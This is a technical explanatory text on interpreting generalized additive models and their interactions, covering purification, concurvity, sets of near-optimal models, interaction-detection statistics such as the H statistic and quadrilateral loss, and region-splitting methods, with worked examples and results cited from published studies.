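In a GA2M, effects can move between a pairwise term and the curves of its two features. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are fair coins with values 0 or 1, the function f = x₁x₂ is 1 only when both coins show 1. One model of f has flat curves for both features and a pair table with 1 where both coins show 1 and 0 elsewhere. A second has a constant of 0.25, two curves that go from −0.25 to +0.25, and a pair table with +0.25 where the coins match and −0.25 where they differ. In a third, both curves rise from 0 to 1, and the pair table subtracts 1 whenever at least one coin shows 1. All three models make the same predictions in all four cases, so they would fit any dataset equally well.

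Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that ordinary regression formulas have the same problem. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, so an analyst can write it with two main effects or with none. They resolve the ambiguity by choosing the functional ANOVA, in which a pair's table averages zero for every value of either feature. Purification converts any version of a model into that one:

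1. Choose a weight for each cell of the pair's table, such as the share of training rows that fall in it.
2. For each value of x₁, compute the weighted average of the table's entries. Subtract it from those entries and add it to the curve for x₁ at that value.
3. Do the same for each value of x₂.
4. Step 3 can disturb the averages from step 2, so repeat both steps until all the averages are zero.
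5. Subtract each curve's own average and add it to the constant.

If the model has terms for three or more features, the procedure starts with those and works downwards. For the two fair coins, it goes like this:

| Stage | Constant | Curve for x₁ at 0, 1 | Curve for x₂ at 0, 1 | Pair term at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
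| After step 3 | 0 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |
| After step 5 | 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |

One pass is enough here because all cells have the same weight. For unequal weights, Lengerich and colleagues give a bound under which each step at least halves the amount still to be moved. This bound seems too optimistic for correlated features, although the procedure does eventually reach the right answer. If the coins match in 80% of cases, each later sweep over the rows or the columns removes only 40% of what is left, and a closer match makes the procedure even slower.

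The result also depends on how the cells are weighted, just as any main effect depends on how the features are distributed. Suppose the coins are independent and each has the value 1 in 90% of the rows. Purifying with these frequencies as weights gives curves that rise by 0.9, while weighting all cells equally gives curves that rise by 0.5.

Lengerich and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care. An EBM-style GA2M fits its main effects first, so its pair tables should contain little that belongs in the curves. As expected, purification left the age curve almost unchanged. But it altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. This variable appeared in many of the pairs, and near a value of 50, the shape of its purified curve also depended on the choice of weights. Some purified curves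 were more jagged than the originals because the pair tables had contained roughness that a reader of the original curves alone would have missed.

The changes were larger for boosted trees with two splits each, which have no separate stage for fitting main effects. In one such model of California house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean before purification, but not after.

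Hu and colleagues compared three GA2Ms on a million home mortgages. The models were almost equally good at ranking troubled loans above sound ones, with AUCs between 0.850 and 0.856, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one model, which fits straight lines inside the leaves of its trees, included a purification step. It had stronger main effects than the other two for the borrower's credit score, the unemployment rate and several other features. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to purification, but it could also come from the pairs of features each model selected. The EBM, for example, missed the interaction between unemployment and credit score. Purifying all three models with the same weights would have shown how much of the difference was due to purification.

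### How recovery methods divide an interaction

An analyst who recovers effects from a black box must also decide how to handle interactions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) classifies explanation methods by how much the feature distribution influences them and by whether a feature's effect includes none, part or all of each interaction involving that feature.

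The two-coin model that predicts 0, 2, 2 and 8 illustrates the second choice. With fair, independent coins, the main effect of x₁ = 1 is 2, and the interaction is +1 if the other coin also shows 1 and −1 if it doesn't. When both coins show 1, x₁ receives 2 without the interaction, 2.5 with half of it, as in a Shapley value, and 3 with all of it. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, it receives 2, 1.5 and 1. Each rule's two values average 2, so the three rules explain single cases differently but give the same curve.

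Tan and colleagues tested this on a neural network. They took the additive function F₁ on which they had compared networks with additive models, and added three interactions:

F₂ = F₁ + x₁x₂ + |x₃|^(2|x₄|) + sec(x₃x₅x₆)

They trained the large network on 50,000 rows with independent features and recovered its curves by distillation, partial dependence and averaged Shapley values. For each feature they also drew two reference curves. One, which they call the main effect, is the feature's own term in the formula. The other, the total effect, adds the average contribution of the interactions that involve the feature. For x₄ these are

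own term: exp(−2x₄²)

total effect: exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2|x₄| + 1)

where the last fraction is the average of |x₃|^(2|x₄|) over x₃. Between x₄ = 1 and x₄ = 0, the own term rises by 0.86 and the total effect by 1.53, with a sharp point at zero. For x₁ and x₂ the two references coincide, because x₁x₂ averages zero at every value of either feature.

The recovered curves for x₁ and x₂ followed their shared reference, as expected. For x₃, x₄ and x₅, all three methods gave curves much closer to the total effect than to each feature's own term. The curves from averaged Shapley values were closest to the total effect.

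With independent features, this total effect is, despite its name, the main effect of the functional ANOVA up to a constant, so the recovery methods estimated the right quantity. All three methods should then give the same curve, so the remaining differences must be estimation error, rather than slightly different but valid allocations of interactions, as Tan and colleagues conclude. For instance, the distilled trees produced steps, and the averaged Shapley values were computed from fewer points than partial dependence was.

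When features are dependent, the methods can differ even with unlimited data, as in the earlier example of x₁x₂ with correlated features.

An analyst can also plot a slice of the black box by varying one feature and holding the others fixed. In the two-coin model, the slice for x₁ rises by 2 if x₂ is fixed at 0 and by 6 if it is fixed at 1. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) plots slices of neural networks for California house prices, with the other features at their averages. Di Cecco trained the networks with a penalty on interactions and varied its strength. As the penalty grew, the slices for median income and house age hardly changed, but those for latitude and longitude kept changing shape until nearly all interactions were gone. Di Cecco therefore regards the slices of the unpenalized network as artefacts of the point at which the other features were fixed.

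### Correlated features and concurvity

Additive models without any pairwise terms can disagree too. As with the coins that always match, the data can't determine how to split an effect between two identical features. Statisticians call such dependence between features concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of functions g, not all zero, and a constant c such that

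c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

on every row. One can then add any multiple of these functions to the model's curves without changing its predictions on the data.

A table of correlations may not reveal this. Siems and colleagues drew x₁ from a normal distribution centred on zero and set both x₂ and the outcome equal to |x₁|. The two features are uncorrelated, but a model can predict the outcome perfectly with the curve x₂, the curve |x₁|, or half of each. When they trained a NAM on these data, the outputs of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92, which means that the NAM used both features.

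Concurvity in real data is usually approximate. In a bicycle-rental experiment, Tan and colleagues raised the outcome at certain temperatures, and the resulting bump also appeared in the curve for "feeling temperature". The two features have a correlation of 0.988, so a straight line through one leaves only about 2.4% of the other's variance unexplained, and few rows can show which feature the bump belongs to. Tan and colleagues also raised the outcome for humidity between 55 and 65. Humidity has no correlation above 0.35 with any other feature. Among the unmodified features, they report a stray bump only for feeling temperature.

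*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* gives an example in which the outcome is known to depend on x₁, x₅ and x₆, and x₅ is x₃² plus a little noise. NAMs that used x₁, x₅ and x₆ had an average error of 0.528, and NAMs that used x₃ instead of x₅ had an average error of 0.539. Noise in the outcome alone accounts for 0.5. An analyst who saw only a NAM that used x₃ would conclude that the outcome depends on x₃, and would have little reason to doubt this given the model's accuracy.

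More flexible curves make concurvity worse because they can reproduce more of the relationships between features. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case where one term of an additive model is a deep network with many inputs. If the network can reproduce any effect of the other covariates, its estimated contribution can include any amount of their effects.

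Siems and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages the curves from overlapping. During training they minimize

prediction error + λ · (average of |Corr(fⱼ(xⱼ), fₖ(xₖ))| over all pairs of features)

They tested the penalty on the California data by training 60 NAMs with it that differed only in their random initial weights, and another 60 without it. The contributions of population and the number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other out without the penalty, but both were small with it. The importance scores of correlated features also varied less from one network to the next when the penalty was used. Median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, had nearly the same curve in both groups.

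More stable curves are not necessarily more correct. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical features, the penalty made it rely on one of them, and the random initial weights determined which. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, the NAM relied on the true predictor more often than on the other feature. The penalized networks also tended to rely on one feature of each correlated pair in the California data, such as latitude and longitude.

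The penalty can even rule out the right answer. If the true function is x₁ + x₂ and the features are correlated, the true main effects are correlated too, so the penalty pushes the learned curves away from them. This may partly explain why the error on the California data rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* adds that the penalty only targets linear correlation. In a test with two strongly correlated features, the penalty made the learned curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly.

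### What the training algorithm prefers

When several models fit the data about equally well, the training algorithm determines which one is chosen. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained additive models with several algorithms on ten classification datasets. Four of the algorithms (an EBM, boosted stumps, splines and a method that favours flat curves with few jumps) had an average AUC between 0.864 and 0.866.

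Their main example is COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida that researchers use to study racial bias in predictions of reoffending. Chang and colleagues also built a greedy EBM, which always boosts the feature that reduces the error most, instead of cycling through all features. Its AUC on COMPAS was 0.745, against 0.743 for both the standard EBM and the splines. The greedy model showed almost no effect of race, whereas the splines and the standard EBM showed clear effects. Risk rose strongly with length of stay in the spline model but not at all in the flat-curve model, which had an AUC of 0.742.

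Chang and colleagues attribute the flat race curve to greedy selection. Race has a modest effect compared with other features, and a greedy algorithm can capture much of it through stronger features that are correlated with race. An auditor who looked only at the race curve would find no bias. The current EBM software mixes greedy and cyclic steps, so it matches neither the greedy model nor the purely cyclic EBM in this comparison.

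The greedy model was also less accurate for some small groups. On census data, its loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The differences for the smallest groups in COMPAS are hard to interpret because one of these groups has only 11 members.

Chang and colleagues tested which algorithms recover the right curves by keeping the real features but generating new outcomes from a fitted additive model, so they knew the true curves. Each algorithm tended to do best when the outcomes came from a model of its own kind. Splines missed sharp jumps, and tree-based models added jumps to smooth curves.

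This weakens one of Chang and colleagues' own findings. In the real intensive-care data, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. They think doctors begin more aggressive treatment at these thresholds. But when they generated outcomes from a smooth spline model, the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The dips in the real data may well reflect treatment decisions, but the curve alone can't establish this.

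The order of fitting can also distort a curve. Hu and colleagues simulated outcomes with several interactions and compared an EBM with two GA2Ms that adjust their main effects again after fitting pairwise interactions. When the features were independent, the three models learned similar main effects. With correlations of 0.5, the EBM's curves for two features bent upwards in a region where the true effects were flat, although neither feature was part of any interaction. An EBM fits single features first, so it may use a correlated feature as a substitute for an interaction between others. It then freezes the curves before fitting the interactions, so it can't correct them later. In this simulation, the problem was also visible in the EBM's accuracy. Its mean squared error was 0.95, compared with 0.35 and 0.37 for the other two models.

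### Sets of nearly optimal models

Equally accurate models can have quite different curves for the same feature. Suppose the features are independent, the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and the true effect of one feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that leaves this feature out has a flat curve for it, which raises the mean squared error by 0.01 and lowers R² by one percentage point. A model that doubles the effect has a curve twice as tall as it should be, but its error rises by the same amount, so the two models are equally accurate.

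Leo Breiman called the existence of many good but different models the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the outcomes causes this effect. Good additive models can differ even in which features they use. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), some use few features with complicated curves, while others use more features with simpler curves.

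Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, compute a whole set of such models instead of a single one. They divide each feature into bins, so that a list of numbers w, the heights of all the steps, describes the entire model. The set contains every w whose loss, including penalties for complexity, is below a chosen limit, such as 1% above the minimum. With fixed bins, they approximate the set by an ellipsoid,

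(w − c)ᵀ Q (w − c) ≤ 1

where c is its centre and the matrix Q determines how far w can move in each direction. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the loss rises slowly. Changing the height of a bin with very few rows is one such direction, and moving an effect from one correlated feature to another is a second.

The analyst can then search the ellipsoid for the smallest and largest importance that a feature has in any good model. On a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was important even in the model that relied on it least, so its importance doesn't depend on which good model one trains. The shape of the blood pressure curve was less certain. It had a jump near 60, but the set also contained a model in which the curve fell steadily. Zhong and colleagues also looked for a curve without the jump and with specific heights on either side. No model in the set had one, and the closest still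 had a small jump.

The curve for the lung measurement in the intensive-care data also has a sharp dip near 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward one. The bin at that jump contained only 0.012% of the rows, so its height barely affects the loss. The earlier explanation of the dip at 332, that the dataset gives this value to patients who never had the measurement, could still be right. There must be far more of those patients than this bin contains, so the unstable jump is probably in a neighbouring bin.

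The 1% limit is arbitrary, and a looser one would allow more varied curves. The set also differs from a confidence interval, which describes how much an algorithm's curve would vary across new samples of data.

Accurate models sometimes learn the same main effects. Di Cecco trained additive models on the California data using several methods, including a NAM and the classical procedure that refits one curve at a time. The methods that converged learned the same shape functions. Siems and colleagues also found agreement for median income, but not for strongly correlated features, so agreement is most likely where there is plenty of data and little concurvity.

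### Finding the source of a disagreement

The first step is to compare the models' predictions, including those for rows in which the analyst has changed only one column. If two models agree on all of these, they are the same function, and any difference between their main effects comes from how the main effect is defined. Applying the same definition to both, with the same weights, should remove the difference. The three versions of x₁x₂ differ for this reason, as do the partial dependence and conditional plots of a single network.

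Estimation error changes when the analyst repeats the work. An accidental jump in a nearly empty bin may disappear with a new sample, and the differences between the recovered curves for F₂ should shrink with more data and better approximations. But some errors recur on every sample, so repetition doesn't reveal them. A spline will always smooth over a real jump, and an EBM can make the same mistake with correlated features each time. Finding these errors requires comparing different algorithms or testing them on simulated data with known curves.

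If the predictions differ on the altered rows, the models have learned different functions. This is always true of two purely additive models whose centred curves differ, because they have no pairwise terms that could contain part of an effect. In the COMPAS example, changing a defendant's race would change the spline model's prediction but hardly affect the greedy model's. Each curve correctly describes its own model, and the two models could treat the same defendant differently despite their similar accuracy.

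Such differences can be impossible to resolve with the available data. If two models attribute the bump in bicycle rentals to different temperature columns, their predictions would differ most on days when the two temperatures are far apart, and the dataset has almost no such days. Choosing between the models would require new data from such days or outside knowledge of which temperature cyclists respond to.

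## How much of a model do main-effect curves miss when features interact?

No set of one-feature curves can reproduce a model that contains interactions, even with unlimited data and a perfect recovery method. If the features are independent, the functional ANOVA gives the exact size of the loss. The best additive approximation is then the constant plus the main effects, which misses exactly the interactions. If I is the sum of all the interactions in the model f, the highest fidelity that any additive explanation can reach is

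R² = 1 − Var(I)/Var(f)

### The same function on different data

This limit can be as low as zero. The exclusive-or of two binary features, x₁ and x₂, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is ½ whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true for x₂. Both main effects are therefore flat, and the best additive explanation predicts ½ for every input. An analyst who saw only the curves would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine the output.

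The product f = x₁x₂ loses less. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p, then

x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

Each main effect has a variance of p³(1 − p), and the interaction has a variance of p²(1 − p)². The main effects together therefore account for 2p/(1 + p) of the total variance. The table compares this share with the one for the exclusive-or.

| Probability that each feature is 1 | Share for the exclusive-or | Share for the product |
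|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 95% |

Because fidelity depends on the data, a bank that measures an R² of 0.95 on its current customers can't assume the same figure for a new market, even if the model stays the same.

A good average fit can also hide large errors in rare cases. When each feature is 1 nine times in ten, the best additive approximation to the product predicts 0.99 when both are 1, close to the true value of 1. When both are 0, it predicts −0.81 instead of 0. These cases make up only 1% of the total but produce 81% of the squared error.

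When features are dependent, the variance of the interactions is only an upper limit on the loss, because an additive student can use one feature as a substitute for an interaction between others. In the earlier three-feature example, where x₃ usually equalled x₁x₂, the student lost 36% of the variance instead of all of it.

### Five neural networks and their additive explanations

Tan and colleagues measured the loss on five real datasets. On each, they trained a neural network with two layers of 512 units and explained it with several sets of additive curves. The datasets cover hourly bicycle rentals (Bikeshare), risk scores from an online lender (Loan), a public classification benchmark (Magic), deaths from pneumonia, and credit applications from a 2018 competition run by the scoring company FICO. The table compares predictions with the true outcomes, so it shows accuracy, not fidelity.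 A lower root mean squared error (RMSE) or a higher AUC is better.

| Predictor | Bikeshare (RMSE) | Loan (RMSE) | Magic (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 0.941 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Additive student | 0.98 | 2.35 | 0.908 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Student with pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 0.908 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 0.828 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
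| Averaged Shapley values | 1.02 | 5.10 | 0.890 | 0.823 | 0.794 |

On the FICO and pneumonia data, the additive student is no less accurate than the network. On Bikeshare, its squared error is almost seven times the network's, and adding pairwise interactions removes about three quarters of the difference.

The most important pair of features on Bikeshare is the hour and whether it is a working day. On working days, demand peaks from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening. At weekends, demand is very low at those times and peaks between 10 and 4. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns, so it is too low for the working-day rush hours and too high for the same hours on a Sunday. The two features also interact with temperature. A student with only pairwise terms can't represent this three-way interaction, which may explain part of the remaining gap between 0.60 and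 0.38.

Readers can't see this problem in the curves. In a user study with the same network, Tan and colleagues gave 24 people either five additive curves or a decision tree of similar accuracy. When asked about the effect of the hour, 42% of those with the curves mentioned commuting or rush hours, and nobody with the tree did. Tan and colleagues count this in favour of the curves, but the pattern holds only on working days, which readers couldn't have learned from the additive curves.

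The loss comes from averaging over rows. Each row's Shapley values add up to the prediction for that row, interactions included. Before averaging, their error on Bikeshare was 0.37, about the same as the network's. Averaging them by feature value raised the error to 1.02.

Some of the error in the table comes from sources other than interactions. On the Loan data, the partial dependence curves and the averaged Shapley values have about twice the error of the student's curves. If the features were independent, all three methods would estimate the same curves, so the difference must come from correlated features or estimation error. For partial dependence, Tan and colleagues attribute it to curves that are much too smooth.

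*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports fidelity separately. This table gives the root mean squared difference between each explanation and the network's output. The units differ between columns, and the output is in log-odds for the last three datasets.

| Explanation | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
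|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive student | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The pneumonia student model is as accurate as the network it mimics, but their predicted odds of a patient dying typically differ by a factor of about 1.4 (0.35 in log-odds). Equal accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the curves explain the network's individual predictions.

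The two tables also suggest how much of the missing interactions was real. If everything the student left out had been signal, its squared error would be roughly the network's squared error plus the squared difference between the two models' predictions. On Bikeshare this predicts an error of 1.00, close to the actual 0.98, so nearly all the missing interactions were real. On the Loan data it predicts 2.58, but the actual error was 2.35, so part of what the student left out was probably the network's mistakes.

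A more accurate network can be harder to explain with curves. On Bikeshare, Tan and colleagues also distilled a network with only eight hidden units, which had an error of 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the large network. The small network's student differed from it by 0.64, and the large network's student differed from its network by 0.92. On the FICO data, the difference was larger for the small network, at 0.21 compared with 0.15.

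### Detecting interactions behind a curve

A flat main effect can belong to an irrelevant feature or to half of an exclusive-or, so an analyst needs some other way to find out whether a feature interacts. Friedman and Popescu proposed the H statistic for this in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). If feature j doesn't interact with anything, the centred prediction is the sum of two centred partial dependence functions, one for feature j and one for all the other features jointly. The statistic measures how far the model departs from this sum:

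Hⱼ² = Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − PDⱼ(xᵢ) − PD₋ⱼ(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

Here PD₋ⱼ is the joint partial dependence function for the other features, and all functions average zero. A similar ratio for two features compares their joint partial dependence with the sum of their separate curves. With independent features, Hⱼ² is the share of the model's variance that comes from interactions involving feature j. This share is 1/9 for each feature in the two-coin model that predicts 0, 2, 2 and 8, and 1 for each feature of the exclusive-or.

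*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* notes that the H-statistic has no agreed threshold for a strong interaction, can be unstable when estimated from a subsample of the data, and can exceed 1. Suppose f = (x₁ − x₂)² and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The two features are nearly equal in the data, so the predictions hardly vary. But partial dependence mixes values of x₁ and x₂ that seldom occur together, and it produces two steep parabolas whose sum is so far from the model that H² is about 90.

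The H statistic can also rank pairs wrongly. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applied it to boosted trees trained on simulated data in which only x₁ and x₂ interact. The pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) got the highest values, although none of these four features affects the outcome. A likely reason is that the ratio for a pair divides by the variance of the pair's joint effect. This variance is tiny for irrelevant features, so a little noise can produce a large ratio. Friedman and Popescu had noted that only features that matter to the model need to be tested, a restriction that would have excluded both pairs.

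Another approach is to look at individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each of which shows how the prediction for one row changes as one feature varies. Partial dependence is the average of these curves over all rows. Without interactions, all the ICE curves for a feature are parallel. In the two-coin model, the centred curve for x₁ runs from −1 to +1 in rows where x₂ is 0 and from −3 to +3 in rows where x₂ is 1, while the average runs from −2 to +2. The mean squared distance between the centred curves and their average is 1, which equals the variance of the interaction.

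In general, when features are independent, the spread of a feature's centred ICE curves equals the variance of all interactions involving that feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proves that, within any region of the data, this spread is also the smallest error a single curve can have, and uses it to build models with conditional effects.

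A scatter plot of Shapley values spreads out for the same reason, but it understates complex interactions. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its features, so a pairwise interaction contributes only a quarter of its variance to the spread and a three-way interaction a ninth. Neither plot shows which other features cause the spread, though colouring the curves or points by a second feature can help when the pattern is simple.

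Some spread is always due to chance, because flexible models learn small interactions from noise. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues account for this by shuffling the outcomes, retraining the model and measuring the spread again, typically 100 or 200 times. A feature counts as interacting only if its spread in the original model exceeds 95% of the shuffled results. They tested the procedure on data in which x₁ and x₂ interact, x₃ is strongly correlated with x₂, and x₄ is irrelevant. The H statistic was above zero even for x₄. The shuffling procedure correctly rejected x₃ and x₄ and nearly always kept x₁ and x₂, but it requires retraining the model after every shuffle.

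### The quadrilateral loss

Di Cecco tests a model for additivity without drawing any curves. The test takes two rows, x and x̃, and exchanges their values of feature i. It then combines the predictions for the two original rows and the two altered ones:

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x̃ᵢ) − f(x̃ with xᵢ) + f(x̃)

In an additive model, every contribution is added once and subtracted once, so Qᵢ is zero. For the exclusive-or, exchanging x₁ between the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so Q₁ is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Di Cecco proves that, if all combinations of feature values are possible, only additive functions have Qᵢ equal to zero for every feature and every pair of rows.

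With independent features, the average of Qᵢ² is four times the variance of the interactions involving feature i, so it measures the same thing as the spread of the ICE curves. It needs only four predictions for each pair of rows. It also works for ReLU networks, unlike the more obvious test of whether the slope in one feature changes with another. The slopes of a ReLU network are constant except at its kinks, so that test would find no interaction at almost every point.

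The quadrilateral loss is the average of Qᵢ² over features and pairs of rows, and Di Cecco adds it to the training objective as a penalty. On the California housing data, a weak penalty cut the quadrilateral loss by 91%, from 0.855 to 0.073, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of what additive curves would have missed in the original network therefore did little to improve its predictions. Removing nearly all interactions, however, raised the error to 0.470. On a small wine dataset, moderate penalties improved accuracy in all ten repetitions.

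The size of an interaction was a poor guide to its usefulness. In one run on the California data, latitude and longitude had the largest interactions before the penalty took effect, but these later shrank more than a thousandfold. Average occupancy had the smallest interactions, but they shrank only sixfold and ended up the largest. Across twenty runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between interaction sizes before and after the penalty was only 0.25. An analyst who chooses pairs for a GA2M by the size of their interactions in a black box could easily choose the wrong ones.

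The test has the same weakness as partial dependence when features are correlated, because swapping one value between two rows can create cases that never occur. Features with a few extreme values, such as average occupancy, can also dominate the average.

### Separate curves for separate regions

An analyst who finds an interaction can split the data into groups and draw new curves for each. In the two-coin model, splitting on x₂ gives one group in which x₁ adds 2 and another in which it adds 6, and both curves are exact. Herbinger and colleagues automate the search for such regions with a method called GADGET:

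1. Compute the centred ICE curves, or other local effects, for each feature of interest.
2. For every candidate cut on every candidate feature, divide the rows into two groups and add up the squared distances between the curves and their group's average.
3. Keep the cut with the smallest total.
4. Repeat within each group until the groups are small or further cuts bring little improvement.

The method chooses cuts by the spread of the effects instead of the error in the outcomes, so it can solve the exclusive-or with a single cut on x₂, where an ordinary decision tree has no useful first cut. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough cuts will remove all of the spread if every interacting feature is a candidate for cutting.

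For a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals, GADGET used accumulated local effects because several weather features are correlated. A single split on working day removed 88% of the spread in the local effects of hour and working day. The separate curves for working and non-working days showed two daily patterns that the overall hour curve had averaged together. When temperature was also a candidate for splitting, GADGET split the working days again by temperature, which reduced the spread for hour by another 15%.

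Regions can also reveal differences between groups of people that an average hides. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the COMPAS risk categories of 3,373 defendants. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. Splitting the defendants by age and number of prior crimes into four regions removed 86% of the spread. The differences by ethnicity and gender were larger in two of these regions, those of people over 32 with more than four prior crimes and of younger people with few.

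The method works best when an interaction changes abruptly between a few groups. For a smooth interaction such as x₁x₂, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, one cut at x₂ = 0 leaves a quarter of the interaction's variance and three cuts leave a sixteenth. Each additional region adds another set of plots. On an email dataset with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues first narrowed the analysis to 12 features, and splitting the data into five regions then removed 67% of the spread for those 12.

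The result also depends on the kind of local effect used. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 between two features, GADGET chose the right feature for the first cut in all 30 repetitions with accumulated local effects, but in only 70% with partial dependence. With Shapley values, it often missed higher-order interactions. Unless it recalculated the values after each cut, it made a second level of cuts in only about 10% of repetitions, compared with about 90% for the other two methods.

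*GRANITE* (2026) extends this approach to disagreements between explanation methods. For example, if one method leaves out the interaction 3x₁x₂ and another assigns all of it to x₁, their explanations differ by that term. GRANITE splits the data on x₂ so that the difference is small within each region.

### Larger models and more complex interactions

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) tested five explainers on 2,000 random formulas that varied in the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. All features were independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The explanations moved further from the true contributions as each of these numbers grew. Kernel SHAP had the smallest errors.

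As in their 2023 comparison, Carmichael and Scheirer compared only the totals for features that share a term, so explainers weren't penalized for how they divided an interaction among its features. Exact Shapley values would get a perfect score. The growing errors of Kernel SHAP must therefore come from its approximations, which become harder because each new feature doubles the number of possible feature sets. For partial dependence, the errors also include the interactions that its curves leave out.

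Kernel SHAP ran on 91% of the formulas, partial dependence on 82% and LIME on only 39%, so their average errors are not strictly comparable. LIME seemed to improve with more features because the large formulas it could handle were simple.

Carmichael and Scheirer also warn that an explanation can predict well even when it attributes the prediction to the wrong features. On models trained on real data, they ranked explainers by how accurately the feature contributions added up to a prediction, and again by how close the individual contributions were to the true ones. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, but each correlation is very noisy because it is based on only four or five explainers.

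### Products instead of sums

Liu and Hiabu argue that for some functions a sum is simply the wrong form. They simulate an outcome with the formula

f = x₁² · x₂ · (1 + x₃)

where the features are independent and normally distributed, x₁ with a mean of 0 and the other two with a mean of −1. The factor 1 + x₃ averages zero, so the partial dependence on x₁ is completely flat, although x₁ scales every prediction. Every model that they trained on these data, including boosted trees, had a nearly flat curve for x₁.

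With their standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 0.8 for the three features, the variance of f divides as follows:

| Part of the decomposition | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₃ | 0.64 | 10% |
| Main effects of x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0% |
| Interaction of x₁ and x₃ | 1.28 | 21% |
| Interaction of x₂ and x₃ | 1.44 | 23% |
| Interaction of all three | 2.88 | 46% |

Additive curves can thus reach an R² of at most 0.10, and a GA2M that includes every pair of features can reach at most 0.54. Yet the formula is a product of three one-feature functions, each of which would be easy to plot.

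Shapley values don't solve the problem, because a feature's main effect and its interactions can cancel. If a feature has a main effect of +1 in some row and a pairwise interaction of −2, its Shapley value there is the main effect plus half the interaction, or 1 − 1 = 0, and the feature seems to have no influence on that prediction.

As an alternative, Liu and Hiabu propose Tensor Separation Learning, which builds a prediction from products. Each stage of the model is the difference between two products, and each product contains one curve per feature:

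stage = a · u₁(x₁) · u₂(x₂) · … · uₚ(xₚ) − b · v₁(x₁) · v₂(x₂) · … · vₚ(xₚ)

The algorithm fits each new stage to the residuals of the earlier ones and then readjusts the constants a and b of all stages. All the curves u and v are positive, so a higher curve always makes its product larger. When the features are independent, the partial dependence of a single product on x₁ is u₁ times a positive constant, because averaging over the other features only rescales the curve and can't flatten it. In the simulated example, the curves for x₁ in the two products of the first stage both show the quadratic effect, although they cancel in the partial dependence of the whole model.

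These curves are harder to use than main effects. A reader has to multiply the curves within each product, then subtract and add the products, so no single curve gives a feature's contribution to the prediction. A model with ten stages and eight features has 160 curves. The curves are also not unique. Liu and Hiabu found that repeated fits to resampled data could produce different sets of curves for the same stage, and they had to discard the fits that differed too much before averaging the rest.

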